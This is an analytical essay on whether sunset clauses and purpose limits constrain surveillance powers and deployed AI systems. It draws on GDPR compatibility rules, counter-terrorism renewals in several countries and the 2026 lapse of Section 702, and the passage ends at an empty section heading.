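# Can sunset clauses and purpose limits stop deployed AI systems from being repurposed?

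## What are sunset clauses and purpose limits, and what counts as repurposing?

A sunset clause ends a power or rule on a set date unless someone acts to continue it. A purpose limit requires whoever holds data or runs a system to use it only for purposes stated in advance or compatible with them. Governments and companies offer these limits when they want to introduce something powerful that people might resist if it were permanent or open-ended. For example, a parliament might grant detention powers for two years, or a health agency might promise to use location records only to trace infections.

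Sunset clauses and purpose limits can fail independently of each other. An agency can keep a system to its stated purpose but run it for decades after it should have shut down, or find a new use for it in the first week, years before it expires. Repurposing means putting a system, its data or its outputs to a use outside the authorised one. When this happens gradually, people call it function creep. AI worsens the problem because the same general-purpose model can draft letters and rank job applicants with no change to its software.

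### How a power expires

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date, whereas most laws last until a later law repeals them. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) traces these clauses in English statutes back to about 1500 and describes a revival in recent decades, especially in counter-terrorism law after 2001 and then in pandemic law. Part of their appeal is political, since legislators who would oppose a permanent power will often accept a temporary one.

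The simplest sunset clause sets a fixed end date. Congress passed the US Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its sections to expire on 31 December 2005. Those sections would lapse automatically unless new legislation extended them.

Other clauses include their own renewal procedure. Three sections of Canada's Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001 were set to expire on the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after 31 December 2006 unless both Houses passed a resolution to extend them. Under the UK's Terrorism Act 2006, a minister could delay an expiry by up to a year at a time, but both Houses had to approve each order. Such a decision, usually made by a legislature, is called a renewal vote.

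The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 combined a default expiry date with regular votes that could end its temporary powers early. The Act expired after two years, though ministers could by regulation move the date forward or back for particular provisions. Every six months, MPs also debated a motion to keep the temporary powers in force. If they voted it down, the minister had 21 days to end those provisions.

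A compulsory review is weaker than a sunset clause. It requires someone to examine how a power is working by a set date, but on its own it leaves the power in force even if the findings are damning. Combined with a sunset clause, a review can give legislators evidence for their vote. Molloy and colleagues complain that most of the clauses they examined required approval for an extension without tying that approval to a thorough review.

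It also matters who has to act to renew a power. British ministers usually extend a power by laying an order before Parliament, under one of two procedures. In the affirmative procedure, the order takes effect only if both Houses vote for it. In the negative procedure, it becomes law after a fixed period unless one House objects. If Parliament does nothing, the power lapses under the affirmative procedure but continues under the negative one. A sunset clause with negative renewal is therefore close to a permanent power that either House can veto when it comes up for renewal.

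Expiry by default can work on a large scale. Australia's Legislation Act 2003 made legislative instruments expire after ten years unless the law exempts them or someone defers the date, and a review a decade later found the scheme effective overall. But the scheme is mostly housekeeping, so it is a weak guide to powers that a security agency badly wants to keep. Even when a law does expire, a savings clause can keep orders or activities begun under it valid.

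### Stating a purpose, and departing from it

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, contains a detailed purpose limit for personal data. Its duties fall mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The rule, in Article 5(1)(b), has two parts. Under purpose specification, the controller may collect data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Under compatible use, it may not later process the data in a way incompatible with those purposes.

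A neighbouring provision, storage limitation, sets a time limit without a date. The controller may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require, so a purpose so vague that it never ends would weaken the time limit too.

Under the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), a stated purpose must be detailed enough to show which processing it covers and which it doesn't. The Working Party was the EU's advisory body on data protection, and its opinion interpreted an earlier directive with the same core wording. "Marketing purposes", "future research" and "improving users' experience" will usually be too vague. The controller must settle the purpose by the time it collects the data. If its notice is misleading, regulators will work out the real purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect.

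Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, doubt that purpose specification restrains companies much, because they see it as largely a matter of skilled drafting. A streaming company that may not rely on "improving user experience" can write "provide personalized video recommendations" and do what it had planned. They regard compatible use as a much stronger constraint. Under it, a company that collects an address for billing may not later use it for location-based recommendations. This seems right, but whether a use is compatible depends on the purpose the company first specified. If it had written "billing and local recommendations" at the start, it would have no compatibility problem.

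The compatibility test is looser than its name suggests. The law does not demand that a later use be compatible, only that it not be incompatible, a "double negation" that the Article 29 Working Party took as a deliberate grant of flexibility. A different purpose can pass. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors to weigh:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller
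- the nature of the data, with particular attention to sensitive kinds such as health or criminal records
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or the replacement of names with codes

The list is open-ended. The controller, which is the organisation that wants the new use, applies it first to judge whether that use is allowed, and a regulator may later disagree.

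The Article 29 Working Party illustrated the test with a shop that delivers a weekly box of organic vegetables. Using the customer's address and bank details for each delivery needs no analysis. Sending personal offers on dairy products based on past purchases does need analysis, as does passing the purchase history to a nearby organic butcher, and the results may differ. In another example, the shop uses pricing software that detects the customer's computer and secretly gives Windows users bigger discounts than Apple users. The regulators presented this as obviously incompatible.

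One weakness of the test is that it relies heavily on what a reasonable person would expect, and Biega and Finck point out that expectations follow practice. Conduct that would have shocked people in the 1990s passes the test once it becomes ordinary. Function creep can therefore loosen the standard meant to limit it.

A new use does not have to pass the test if it is based on consent to the new purpose, or on an EU or national law that is necessary and proportionate for certain public objectives. Subject to safeguards, the law also does not treat later use for public-interest archiving, scientific or historical research, or statistics as incompatible. In the UK's version of the regulation, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a separate article, Article 8A, covers when a new purpose is compatible.

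The research route may soon become wider in the EU. The European Commission has proposed that research uses count as compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)", according to EDRi (2026), a digital rights network that opposes reopening the principle at all. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, moved in a similar direction. Its June presidency note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists compatibility for scientific research "without additional requirement" among the draft's simplifications. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported the next day that negotiations still had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own position.

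*What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes rival amendments in the Parliament on the meaning of "research". Several would confirm that developing, training and testing AI systems can qualify, while others would exclude developing or training AI. If the first group prevails and the wider research route survives, a company whose AI work met the definition could train a model on data it had gathered for another purpose without weighing the five factors. It would still need a lawful ground for the processing.

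### Four ways to repurpose a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system has more parts than a customer database. Its core is a trained model, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set during training. The system also includes the operator's standing instructions, the data the model can consult, the tools it can call, the permissions that govern all this, and the users. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as email, databases or code.

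Engineers use their own terms for limits on access. A permission scope is the set of actions a user, program or agent may take and the data it may access. A credential is a digital key or token that proves a program may use a permission, and it often has an expiry date. Least privilege is the security principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. An expiring credential closely resembles a sunset clause. A permission scope resembles a purpose limit less closely, because it controls what someone can do but not why they do it.

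Suppose the vegetable shop installs an AI assistant to help its staff sort out delivery problems. The shop could repurpose it in at least four ways.

| Kind of repurposing | Example | What changes in the system |
|---|---|---|
| New questions to the same data | A manager asks which customers seem short of money | Nothing |
| New users | The shop gives the butcher a login | The list of accounts |
| New data or tools | The shop connects pricing software, so that the assistant can set individual discounts | A connection, and usually a credential |
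| Retraining for another task | The shop trains the model further, on order histories, to predict illness | The model's weights |

An inspector who compared the running system with its approved design could find the butcher's account, the pricing connection or the altered weights. The comparison wouldn't reveal the manager's question, because the manager already had access to order histories for a good reason, and the same model reads the same records under the same permissions. Only the typed question is different. If the shop logs questions, somebody still has to read the log and work out what the question was for. Someone planning van routes might ask "Who has ordered less this month?", and so might someone looking for households in financial trouble.

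Older software gave some unintended protection against repurposing, because a new kind of report often required a programmer to build it. Users can ask a language model for one in plain words. Narrow systems are harder to query in new ways, but their outputs can still be reused for other purposes. A program that reads number plates at a car park can't do anything else, but its list of plates also shows who visited the clinic next door.

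Repurposing is not bad in itself. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that data already gathered may be "genuinely useful" for purposes nobody had specified, and Biega and Finck give the example of using recordings from voice-operated devices to help train algorithms that predict a speaker's health. Repurposing here means a use that lacks authorisation, and sometimes the right response is to authorise it. The GDPR attaches purposes to personal data, but it is harder to say whether a law can attach them to a trained model.

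### When does a limit bind?

A limit is binding if the operator would have acted differently without it. A sunset clause on a surveillance power is therefore not binding if the agency had already lost interest in the power before it lapsed. The clause may be binding even when Parliament renews the power, if the coming vote led officials to drop practices they could not defend.

The number of clauses that expire is therefore not an adequate measure of whether they work. Molloy and colleagues cite the Australian scholars McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, who consider renewal sometimes the most appropriate decision. They also quote John Finn, who studied sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws and judged them by whether they deliver the "informational, distributive and deliberative benefits" they promise. Finn's standard is fair for legislation, but it does not test whether a clause constrains the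 people who run a system. A well-informed debate about surveillance cameras may be good for democracy and still leave every camera running.

The test is difficult to apply because compliance usually goes unreported. If an analyst thinks of a new use for a database, checks the rules and drops the idea, there is no lawsuit or news story. Violations are also hard to detect. Biega and Finck found "virtually no means of checking" whether companies' published purposes match what they do with the data. The public record probably undercounts both compliance and violations, and it is hard to know which it undercounts more.

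In a case Biega and Finck mention, the Spanish regulator in 2020 fined a bank that had processed customer data for sixteen years after the business relationship ended. Purpose limitation did not stop that bank in time, but we don't know how many other banks deleted their files because of the same rule.

Where possible, it helps to compare the same operator before and after a limit took effect, or similar operators with and without one, to see whether the limit works. A burdensome change that an operator made only because of the limit, such as deleting a database, is also good evidence. Software can log the requests that a limit blocked, a record that statutes mostly lack. But the log leaves out people who knew the rule and never tried to break it.

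## Why are temporary security powers so often renewed?

Legislatures usually renew temporary security powers that are due to expire, often after little debate. The best-known cases come from Australia, Britain and the United States. Canada's House of Commons refused a renewal in 2007, but Parliament brought the powers back six years later. Renewal is sometimes justified, so whether a power was renewed matters less than whether the approaching expiry date led anyone to examine it or use it with more restraint.

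### Renewals in four countries

In June 2003 Australia's Parliament allowed its domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, to seek warrants to compel people to answer questions about terrorism and to detain them for up to seven days. According to *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016), the opposition agreed only because the law had a sunset clause. The powers would lapse after three years, and a parliamentary committee would review them before then. The opposition leader described this period as a "test run".

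When the three years ended, Parliament re-enacted the powers for ten years, though the committee had advised five. In 2012 Bret Walker, Australia's independent monitor of security laws, concluded that compulsory questioning was useful but that nobody had produced a scenario, real or hypothetical, in which detention was necessary. ASIO had never asked for a detention warrant. Walker made nine recommendations about questioning, six of them meant to restrain it. By 2016 Parliament had adopted only one of those six, which removed officers' power to kill someone trying to avoid custody. It had adopted two of the other three, including one that dropped the rule that questioning must be a last resort.

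In 2014 Parliament extended the powers again, to September 2018, before the planned review had taken place. The government cited the threat from Iraq and Syria. The same Act required Walker's successor to review the powers again, with a committee review to follow. Blackbourn and McGarrity call this "forum shopping", because overlapping reviews will probably disagree and Parliament can follow whichever it likes. Parliament did not abolish the detention power until 2020, 17 years after creating it, and it kept compulsory questioning.

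British ministers needed a vote in both Houses of Parliament to renew the main counter-terrorism powers, but the votes attracted little interest. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, a blog post from a research project on counter-terrorism review, gives examples. When the House of Lords debated in 2003 whether to renew the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, four members spoke, including the minister who had proposed the renewal. Parliament replaced that power in 2005 with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts without a criminal conviction. Only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing them, in 2006. A somewhat milder regime later replaced control orders, and in 2016 a Commons committee spent 32 minutes on whether to renew it for another five years.

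Attendance is an imperfect measure of scrutiny, since MPs who know the government has the votes have little reason to turn up. The lack of information is more worrying. Richard Arkless, an MP on the 2016 committee, had expected to hear how the measures had worked over the previous five years, but heard nothing about it. In 2009 the Lords debated whether to keep letting police hold terrorism suspects for longer before charge. Baroness Neville-Jones said that such a "short and incomplete debate" was no basis for supporting a change that could affect security.

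Britain has also let a power lapse. Police could hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days before charging them, but in January 2011 the limit fell back to 14 days because a new coalition government chose not to ask Parliament to renew the longer limit.

In 2006, the US Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act sections that had been due to expire at the end of 2005. It kept renewing the other two, along with a related power. Brand (2009) noted in *Reauthorization of the USA PATRIOT Act* that all three were due to expire at the end of 2009. One of the two sections allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another. The other, Section 215, gave investigators access to business records. The related "lone wolf" power covered foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group.

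Lungren's *A Congressional Perspective on the PATRIOT Act Extenders* describes how Congress renewed all three powers in session after session. Early in 2011, Congress postponed a February expiry by ninety days to allow more debate, and Waxman and Masters's *Extending Patriot Act Powers* reported that all three were expected to survive. They remained in force until 2015, when they lapsed and Congress restored them within days through the USA Freedom Act. That act also ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records under Section 215.

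On 27 February 2007, Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending two powers in the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001. One let a judge compel a person to answer questions about terrorism, and the other let police arrest someone to prevent an attack. The Conservative government wanted to keep them but had no majority. Most Liberals voted against renewal, although a Liberal government had introduced the powers. Police had never used preventive arrest and no compulsory hearing had taken place, so the vote changed little in practice. In 2013, when the Conservatives had a majority, Parliament re-enacted both powers with a new five-year sunset.

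When the British and Canadian powers lapsed, the government in each case either no longer wanted the power or lacked the votes to keep it. These prominent cases are not a random sample, but they suggest that the make-up of the government matters at least as much as the evidence before the legislature. Australia's Parliament kept renewing a detention power that its own agency had never used.

### Berman's argument that sunset clauses backfire

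The American legal scholar Emily Berman considers sunset clauses worse than useless against harsh security laws. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Legislators who worry about civil liberties insist on an expiry date. Once they have it, they help to pass a harsh law that would otherwise have had more trouble.
2. They expect to judge the law more calmly when it expires, but they are wrong about how much the world will have changed by then.
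3. They also overlook how far the president dominates counter-terrorism policy.
4. The renewal therefore brings no serious re-evaluation, and the original mistakes remain in the law.

Berman concludes that sunset clauses help to entrench the errors they are supposed to correct. This argument requires both that the clauses make laws easier to pass and that legislators fail to correct the mistakes later. The clauses may be a good bargain if they help pass laws whose mistakes legislators later correct, and they merely waste time if they neither win votes nor lead to corrections.

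Some statistical evidence supports the first premise. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007–2009. Of the bills with a sunset provision, 13% became law, against 5% of permanent ones. The gap alone is weak evidence that sunsets help bills pass, because legislators may add an expiry date to a bill that is already in trouble, or to one that is uncontroversial. Fagan and Bilgel tried to isolate the effect by using the number of children a legislator had as a source of variation in the choice to include a sunset, and estimated an average effect of about 60%. This method works only if family size affects a bill's chances in no other way, which is a strong assumption.

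In an experiment reported in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) asked 1,639 US adults to read a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people insured through Medicaid. They randomly varied whether the law had a sunset and whether it leaned liberal, conservative or neither. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but had no such effect on conservatives considering liberal laws. A sunset could also put off a law's supporters, who stand to lose its later benefits, which could explain the small overall effect. The participants were ordinary adults judging health laws in 2019, and legislators voting after a terrorist attack may well behave differently.

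The Australian case fits the first premise better, since the sunset clause did secure the opposition's votes. But the clause did not replace scrutiny. The original bill covered children as young as ten, allowed indefinite detention through successive two-day periods and barred detainees from contacting friends or family. Parliament softened it considerably after months of debate and review by several committees. The sunset clause probably won consent for the harsh provisions that survived.

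Temporary security powers are often renewed partly because legislators who expect a crisis to end tend not to plan for the next one. In 2003, an Australian opposition MP predicted that Parliament would use "commonsense" to judge the terrorist threat after three years. By 2014, the reason for renewing the powers was a different conflict.

The third premise concerns American presidents, but British ministers have a similar advantage. The ministers who ask Parliament to renew a secret power also decide what it learns about how that power has worked. The thorough review that Molloy and colleagues want would help, but the Australian experience suggests that even a good review is not enough if Parliament is free to ignore it.

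One possible remedy is a conditional sunset, which ends a law unless an evaluation finds that it has worked. Underhill and Ayres note that such clauses are still uncommon. With such a clause, Walker's 2012 findings might have ended ASIO's detention power eight years sooner. But the government would have had a strong incentive to find a more sympathetic evaluator, and Parliament did order a second review.

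### Lauenroth's defence

The strongest evidence against Berman's fourth premise comes from US surveillance law, much of it from after 2013. Lauenroth (2025) uses this evidence in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* to argue that expiry dates do force debate and reform.

Congress has to pass a new law to repeal or restrict a permanent security power. The president will probably veto it, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. A temporary power expires unless Congress renews it, so either chamber can end it by declining to renew it. Congress can also attach restrictions to a renewal bill. The president cannot veto the restrictions alone and must choose between a narrower power and none.

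Lauenroth contrasts this with two permanent laws that authorised military force. In 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September and anyone who had harboured them. Several members thought these limits would be enough, but presidents have since invoked the law nearly forty times, including against groups in Niger, Somalia and Yemen. In 2002 Congress authorised force to deal with the threat from Iraq, and in 2020 the Trump administration cited that law to justify killing an Iranian general. Lauenroth concludes that a time limit is "far more potent" than a limit on a power's target or purpose, because presidents can stretch the meaning of a purpose.

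In 2021 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 161 to repeal the 2002 law, but the Senate did not vote on the bill. Lauenroth points out that if the law had been due to expire, the same House votes would have ended it. But members might not have voted the same way, because a vote for repeal is safer when the Senate may block it. Lauenroth also accepts that if the 2001 law had been about to expire in 2014, the pressure to renew it would have been overwhelming, because operations against al-Qaeda and ISIS depended on it. An expiry date lets a reluctant Congress end a power by doing nothing, but it also gives members more reason to fear the consequences of not acting.

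The main evidence for Lauenroth's case is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008 and has always had an expiry date. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without suspicion about each individual. This also picks up messages from Americans in touch with them, and the FBI can search the collected material. Congress made no major changes when it renewed the power in 2012. In January 2018 it added privacy protections, and in April 2024 it went further, requiring FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer and write down their reasons before searching for an American's information. Congress also required audits and ended nearly all FBI searches for evidence of crimes unrelated to national security.

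Before the 2024 vote, the government released an unprecedented number of secret documents about Section 702, including court opinions and internal policies. Lauenroth also counted articles with "Section 702" in the title on Lawfare, a website about national security law, and found five in 2018, all about that January's renewal, and 27 in 2023. These counts are weak evidence of anything except debate among specialists. The documents matter more because Congress could use them to check how the FBI had behaved.

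Lauenroth argues that the reforms might have failed as separate bills, since neither renewal reached two-thirds in either chamber. The 2024 Act passed the House by 273 to 147 and the Senate by 60 to 34. But those votes were on whole packages that also extended the surveillance power. A member who wanted tougher restrictions had good reason to vote no, and might have voted for the privacy rules alone. We therefore can't infer from the totals how a separate reform bill would have fared.

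A renewal bill can also expand the power it renews. The 2024 Act widened the range of companies that the government could compel to assist with surveillance, and Congress rejected the warrant requirement that civil liberties groups had long wanted for searches about Americans. Lauenroth considers the outcome a compromise reached through serious debate. Someone in Berman's position could reply that the government kept its power and could compel more companies to help, in return for more paperwork. I think that reply understates the near-ban on ordinary criminal searches, which is a binding limit if the FBI obeys it.

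Scandal seems to have given Congress a reason to reform Section 702, and the renewal deadline an occasion to do it. In 2012 there was a deadline but no major scandal, and Congress changed little. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about the National Security Agency's surveillance, but Congress did not revise Section 702 until it next came up for renewal, more than four years later. The 2024 reforms followed revelations that FBI staff had misused the power. Lauenroth accepts that leaks, investigations and exposed abuses started the main debates, and claims only that a coming expiry made those debates more serious.

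The end of bulk phone records collection in 2015 has a similar history. Before Congress acted, a federal appeals court had ruled that the programme went beyond what the Patriot Act allowed. The Cato Institute's *Don't Just Let the Sun Go Down on Patriot Powers* warned at the time that the ruling covered only that programme and left room for slightly narrower mass collection. The sunset contributed to the reform, but it is impossible to say how much.

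Lauenroth also disputes Berman's first premise, arguing that sunset clauses don't cause Congress to overreact to attacks. It overreacts with or without them, as the two permanent authorisations of force show. Legislators may even add a sunset clause because they suspect that they are overreacting. Those examples show that Congress can pass a sweeping law without a sunset clause, but a clause could still secure the last few votes needed to pass such a law, as it did in Australia.

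Judging by these cases, Berman is right that a deadline on its own rarely produces a serious re-examination. But the claim that sunsets do not correct bad policy is too strong, given what happened in 2015, 2018 and 2024. Whether sunsets do more harm than good depends on what legislators would have passed without them, and a permanent version of the same law would usually have been worse.

### Evidence from US state governments

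Sunset clauses may work better in some fields than in others. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recommends temporary laws as the normal choice only within "certain well-specified policy domains". US states have extensive experience with sunset clauses. From the 1970s onwards, many adopted general sunset laws, which schedule whole agencies or sets of rules for termination unless the legislature renews them.

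The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes Texas's well-developed process for sunset reviews. Each agency first evaluates itself. The staff of a permanent commission then analyse the agency's performance and costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings. This is far more scrutiny than the British Parliament gave control orders, but it is expensive. Underhill and Ayres cite an earlier survey in which twelve states had given up their sunset reviews, partly because of the cost, heavy lobbying and the failure to close as many agencies as expected.

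Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt tried to measure the economic effect of state sunset laws in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*. They used about 60 years of state data and compared the change in income in states that adopted a sunset law with the change in other states over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without the law, once the researchers adjust for measured differences. For individual states, they also used synthetic control, which compares a state with a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble it before the law.

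In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, a US think tank, Quandt reports that adoption was associated with a rise in real GDP per person of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), the public release of the study's data, gives a much larger estimate of 59.8%, or $14,000. *New Research*, from the Cicero Institute, where Quandt works, gives a range of 27 to 60%.

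Even the lower figure is hard to believe, because it would make the periodic review of state agencies one of the most successful economic policies on record. When Quandt and Jones left out states that lacked a good match, the average effect became "meaningfully smaller". The estimates also varied between groups of adopting states, and some were negative. Under synthetic control, only Tennessee had a robust result, a gain of about $3,000 per person. The largest estimates therefore seem to come from a few unusual states and may partly reflect other differences between states.

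The Cicero Institute attributes the gains to a one-time removal of low-value agencies and rules. Tennessee's law is unusually strict because administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Quandt recommends that legislatures make expiry a real threat, require an active vote and avoid automatic extensions. The advice is sensible, but the study compares states with different laws and histories, so it cannot isolate the effect of each feature.

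Even if the economic estimates are correct, these results are weak evidence about surveillance. GDP can rise while an agency misuses people's data. A clear-out works on bodies that few people would miss, whereas an intelligence agency will fight to keep a power it values. Outsiders can examine a licensing board's costs and results, but secrecy hides much of what a surveillance power achieves. Legislators can also reopen a board if closing it was a mistake, but they risk being blamed for the next attack if they let a surveillance power lapse.

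### The arithmetic of renewal

Simple arithmetic helps explain why the default matters a great deal for some permissions and very little for others. Suppose someone reviews a permission every T days, and it survives each review with probability p. It lasts for the first T days, then for a second period with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on, so its expected life is T(1 + p + p² + …) = T/(1 − p).

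Suppose a permission is reviewed every 90 days by someone who acts on 60% of reviews and approves 90% of the cases they act on. If the permission lapses when the reviewer does nothing, its chance of surviving each review is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and its expected life is 90/0.46, or about 196 days. If it renews when the reviewer does nothing, it also survives the 40% of reviews that the reviewer ignores. Its chance of surviving each review rises to 0.94, and its expected life to 90/0.06, or 1,500 days. With no change in the reviewer's behavior, 8.5% of such permissions would survive four reviews, about a year, under the first rule and 78% under the second.

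The effect of the default depends on how often the reviewer acts. The approval rate in this table stays at 90%.

| Share of reviews acted on | Expected life if silence means lapse | Expected life if silence means renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 123 days | 3,000 days |
| 60% | 196 days | 1,500 days |
| 90% | 474 days | 1,000 days |
| 100% | 900 days | 900 days |

A more diligent reviewer makes permissions last longer if they expire by default, because most decisions are approvals, but makes them end sooner if they renew by default. The default makes no difference if the reviewer always acts.

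Security powers usually belong near the bottom row, because a government that wants to keep a power makes sure the legislature votes on it. This weakens Lauenroth's argument about the default, which is strongest for powers that nobody is working to keep. For powers a government wants to keep, the length of the term and the approval rate matter more. With a 90% chance of approval at each renewal, a power that needs renewal every five years has an expected life of 50 years. Doubling the term to ten years, as Australia's Parliament did, doubles the expected life to 100 years.

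More frequent votes help only if legislators keep taking them seriously. If annual votes become routine and powers survive 98% of them, the expected life of a power is again 50 years. Britain's thinly attended debates suggest this is a real danger.

The formula assumes that the chance of renewal is the same every time and for every permission. If half of all permissions instead have a 50% chance of renewal at each review and the other half have a 98% chance, the first group lasts two review periods on average and the second lasts 50, so the overall average is 26. Applying the formula to the average chance of renewal, 74%, would give fewer than four. A few permissions that nobody dares to end can therefore account for most of the time that temporary powers remain in force.

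Powers can also return or partly continue after a lapse, which the formula doesn't account for. Canada's powers returned after six years and the Patriot Act's after a few days. When US surveillance powers lapsed again in 2020 and 2026, some of the surveillance could continue without a renewal.

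## When an expiry date passes, does the surveillance stop?

Surveillance often continues past the expiry date in the statute. Section 702, the US power to collect foreigners' communications, expired on 12 June 2026. Collection continued, and it can probably go on lawfully until 17 March 2027 because a savings clause preserves existing orders. Legislators write such clauses so that an accidental lapse doesn't interrupt an operation, but the clauses can also prolong a power that the legislature has refused to renew.

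### How Congress let Section 702 lapse

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 lasted only two years, so Congress had to act again by April 2026. House Republicans who wanted stronger privacy rules helped defeat a five-year extension and then an 18-month one (Michigan Public, 2026). Congress then passed a ten-day extension, which Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*, credited to members of both parties who were holding out for a rule requiring the FBI to get a warrant to see Americans' messages.

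On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. According to ABC News (2026), the bill would have increased criminal penalties for abuse and required more paperwork from the FBI, but it had no clear path through the Senate, where it later stalled. The next day, hours before the deadline, Congress passed a second short extension, which cleared the House by 261 votes to 111. The extension's text in the Congressional Record does little more than replace "April 30, 2026" with "June 12, 2026".

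Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and longtime critic of the programme, had threatened to block that second extension. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he relented when the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to ask the government to declassify a surveillance court decision of 17 March. That decision mattered more than the extension because it authorised the surveillance for another year.

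In June the dispute became partly about who would run the intelligence agencies. President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no relevant national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. On 5 June an extension failed in the Senate, with seven Republicans voting against it (Knox, 2026, *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up*). Trump then promised that Pulte would serve only briefly and asked for another short extension. According to Connecticut Public (2026), this changed few minds.

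On 11 June the House rejected that extension by 218 votes to 198. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans against. In a statement, the House Democratic Leadership (2026) called Section 702 "a critical foreign intelligence authority" but refused to renew it without significant reforms, and also objected to Pulte. The repeal took effect automatically on 12 June.

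Some kind of extension would probably have passed if the appointment had been less contentious, so the failure to pass one doesn't show that Congress opposed the surveillance. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had voted for the three-year bill six weeks earlier, and a statement from his office described the power as the country's "most important and irreplaceable foreign intelligence collection tool" (Office of Jim Himes, 2026).

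### Why collection continued

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains the legal machinery. It works in four steps:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification. It sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle what they collect and search it.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification. If the judges approve it, they can authorise surveillance for up to a year.
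3. The government sends directives to communications companies, which must then help to collect the targets' messages.
4. If the law lapses, its savings clause keeps every existing "order, authorization, or directive" in force until its own expiry date. The repealed rules still apply to that surveillance, and the court still supervises it.

The court approved the latest certification on 17 March 2026, so the surveillance can continue for 278 days after the law ends. Approval the previous December would have allowed only about six months, and approval just before the repeal would have allowed almost a year. The surveillance's end date therefore depends on when the last order began, and officials who know the sunset date can time their applications around it.

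Certifications approve procedures and categories of intelligence, so agencies need no new court order to add a target. The savings clause therefore allows new surveillance as well as the completion of what had already begun. The scale is considerable: *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, a news summary from December, gives the government's estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) also notes that the government has still not published the March order.)

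Without a new law, the programme cannot continue in this form after March 2027. The government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Filing hundreds of thousands of applications would be impractical, and many people with useful information do not work for a foreign power. One exception requires no court order, but it covers little beyond channels that only foreign powers use.

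Officials could also look for another legal basis. On 6 June Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to identify which targets it might lose and other ways to collect the same intelligence. They suggested that it draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap. Such an order could not simply recreate Section 702, since a president cannot repeal the statutory rules on surveillance inside the United States. But it could shift some collection abroad, where those rules apply less fully.

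Ending collection would not delete the messages already collected, either. The National Security Agency's published procedures have generally let it keep unreviewed Section 702 material for up to five years after the relevant certification expires. If that rule still applies, analysts could be searching some of these messages in 2032.

### Could companies refuse to cooperate?

The agencies rely on companies to hand over the messages, so before the lapse members of Congress argued about whether companies would continue. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, feared that companies would lose their legal protection. Himes pointed out that a judge might not accept the March certification as sufficient, and said the theory had "never been tested in court". Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, guessed that the programme would probably continue.

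Courts have tested a version of the theory. The Protect America Act of 2007, a temporary law, expired in February 2008, some months before Congress replaced it with Section 702. Yahoo had refused to comply with a directive under the old law, and the government asked the surveillance court to compel it. The court ruled that the savings clause had preserved both the directive and the court's jurisdiction despite the law's expiry, and ordered Yahoo to comply. An appeal court upheld the result without discussing jurisdiction.

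According to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), Congress later strengthened the clause, and a company that defies a valid directive faces fines of $250,000 a day or more. The clause also extends the companies' immunity from lawsuits to the surviving directives, which answers Crawford's concern and, together with the fines, gives companies a strong incentive to comply.

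The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, wanted to persuade members that they could safely reject a renewal that lacked reforms, so it had reason to sound certain. But the Congressional Research Service, which advises both parties, describes the clause in much the same way. Himes's doubt is reasonable only in a narrow sense, because the Yahoo ruling concerned an earlier statute with slightly different wording. A new challenge might also stay secret for a long time. Yahoo could not publicly confirm until 2013 that it was the company in the 2008 case.

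### The fight over restoring the power

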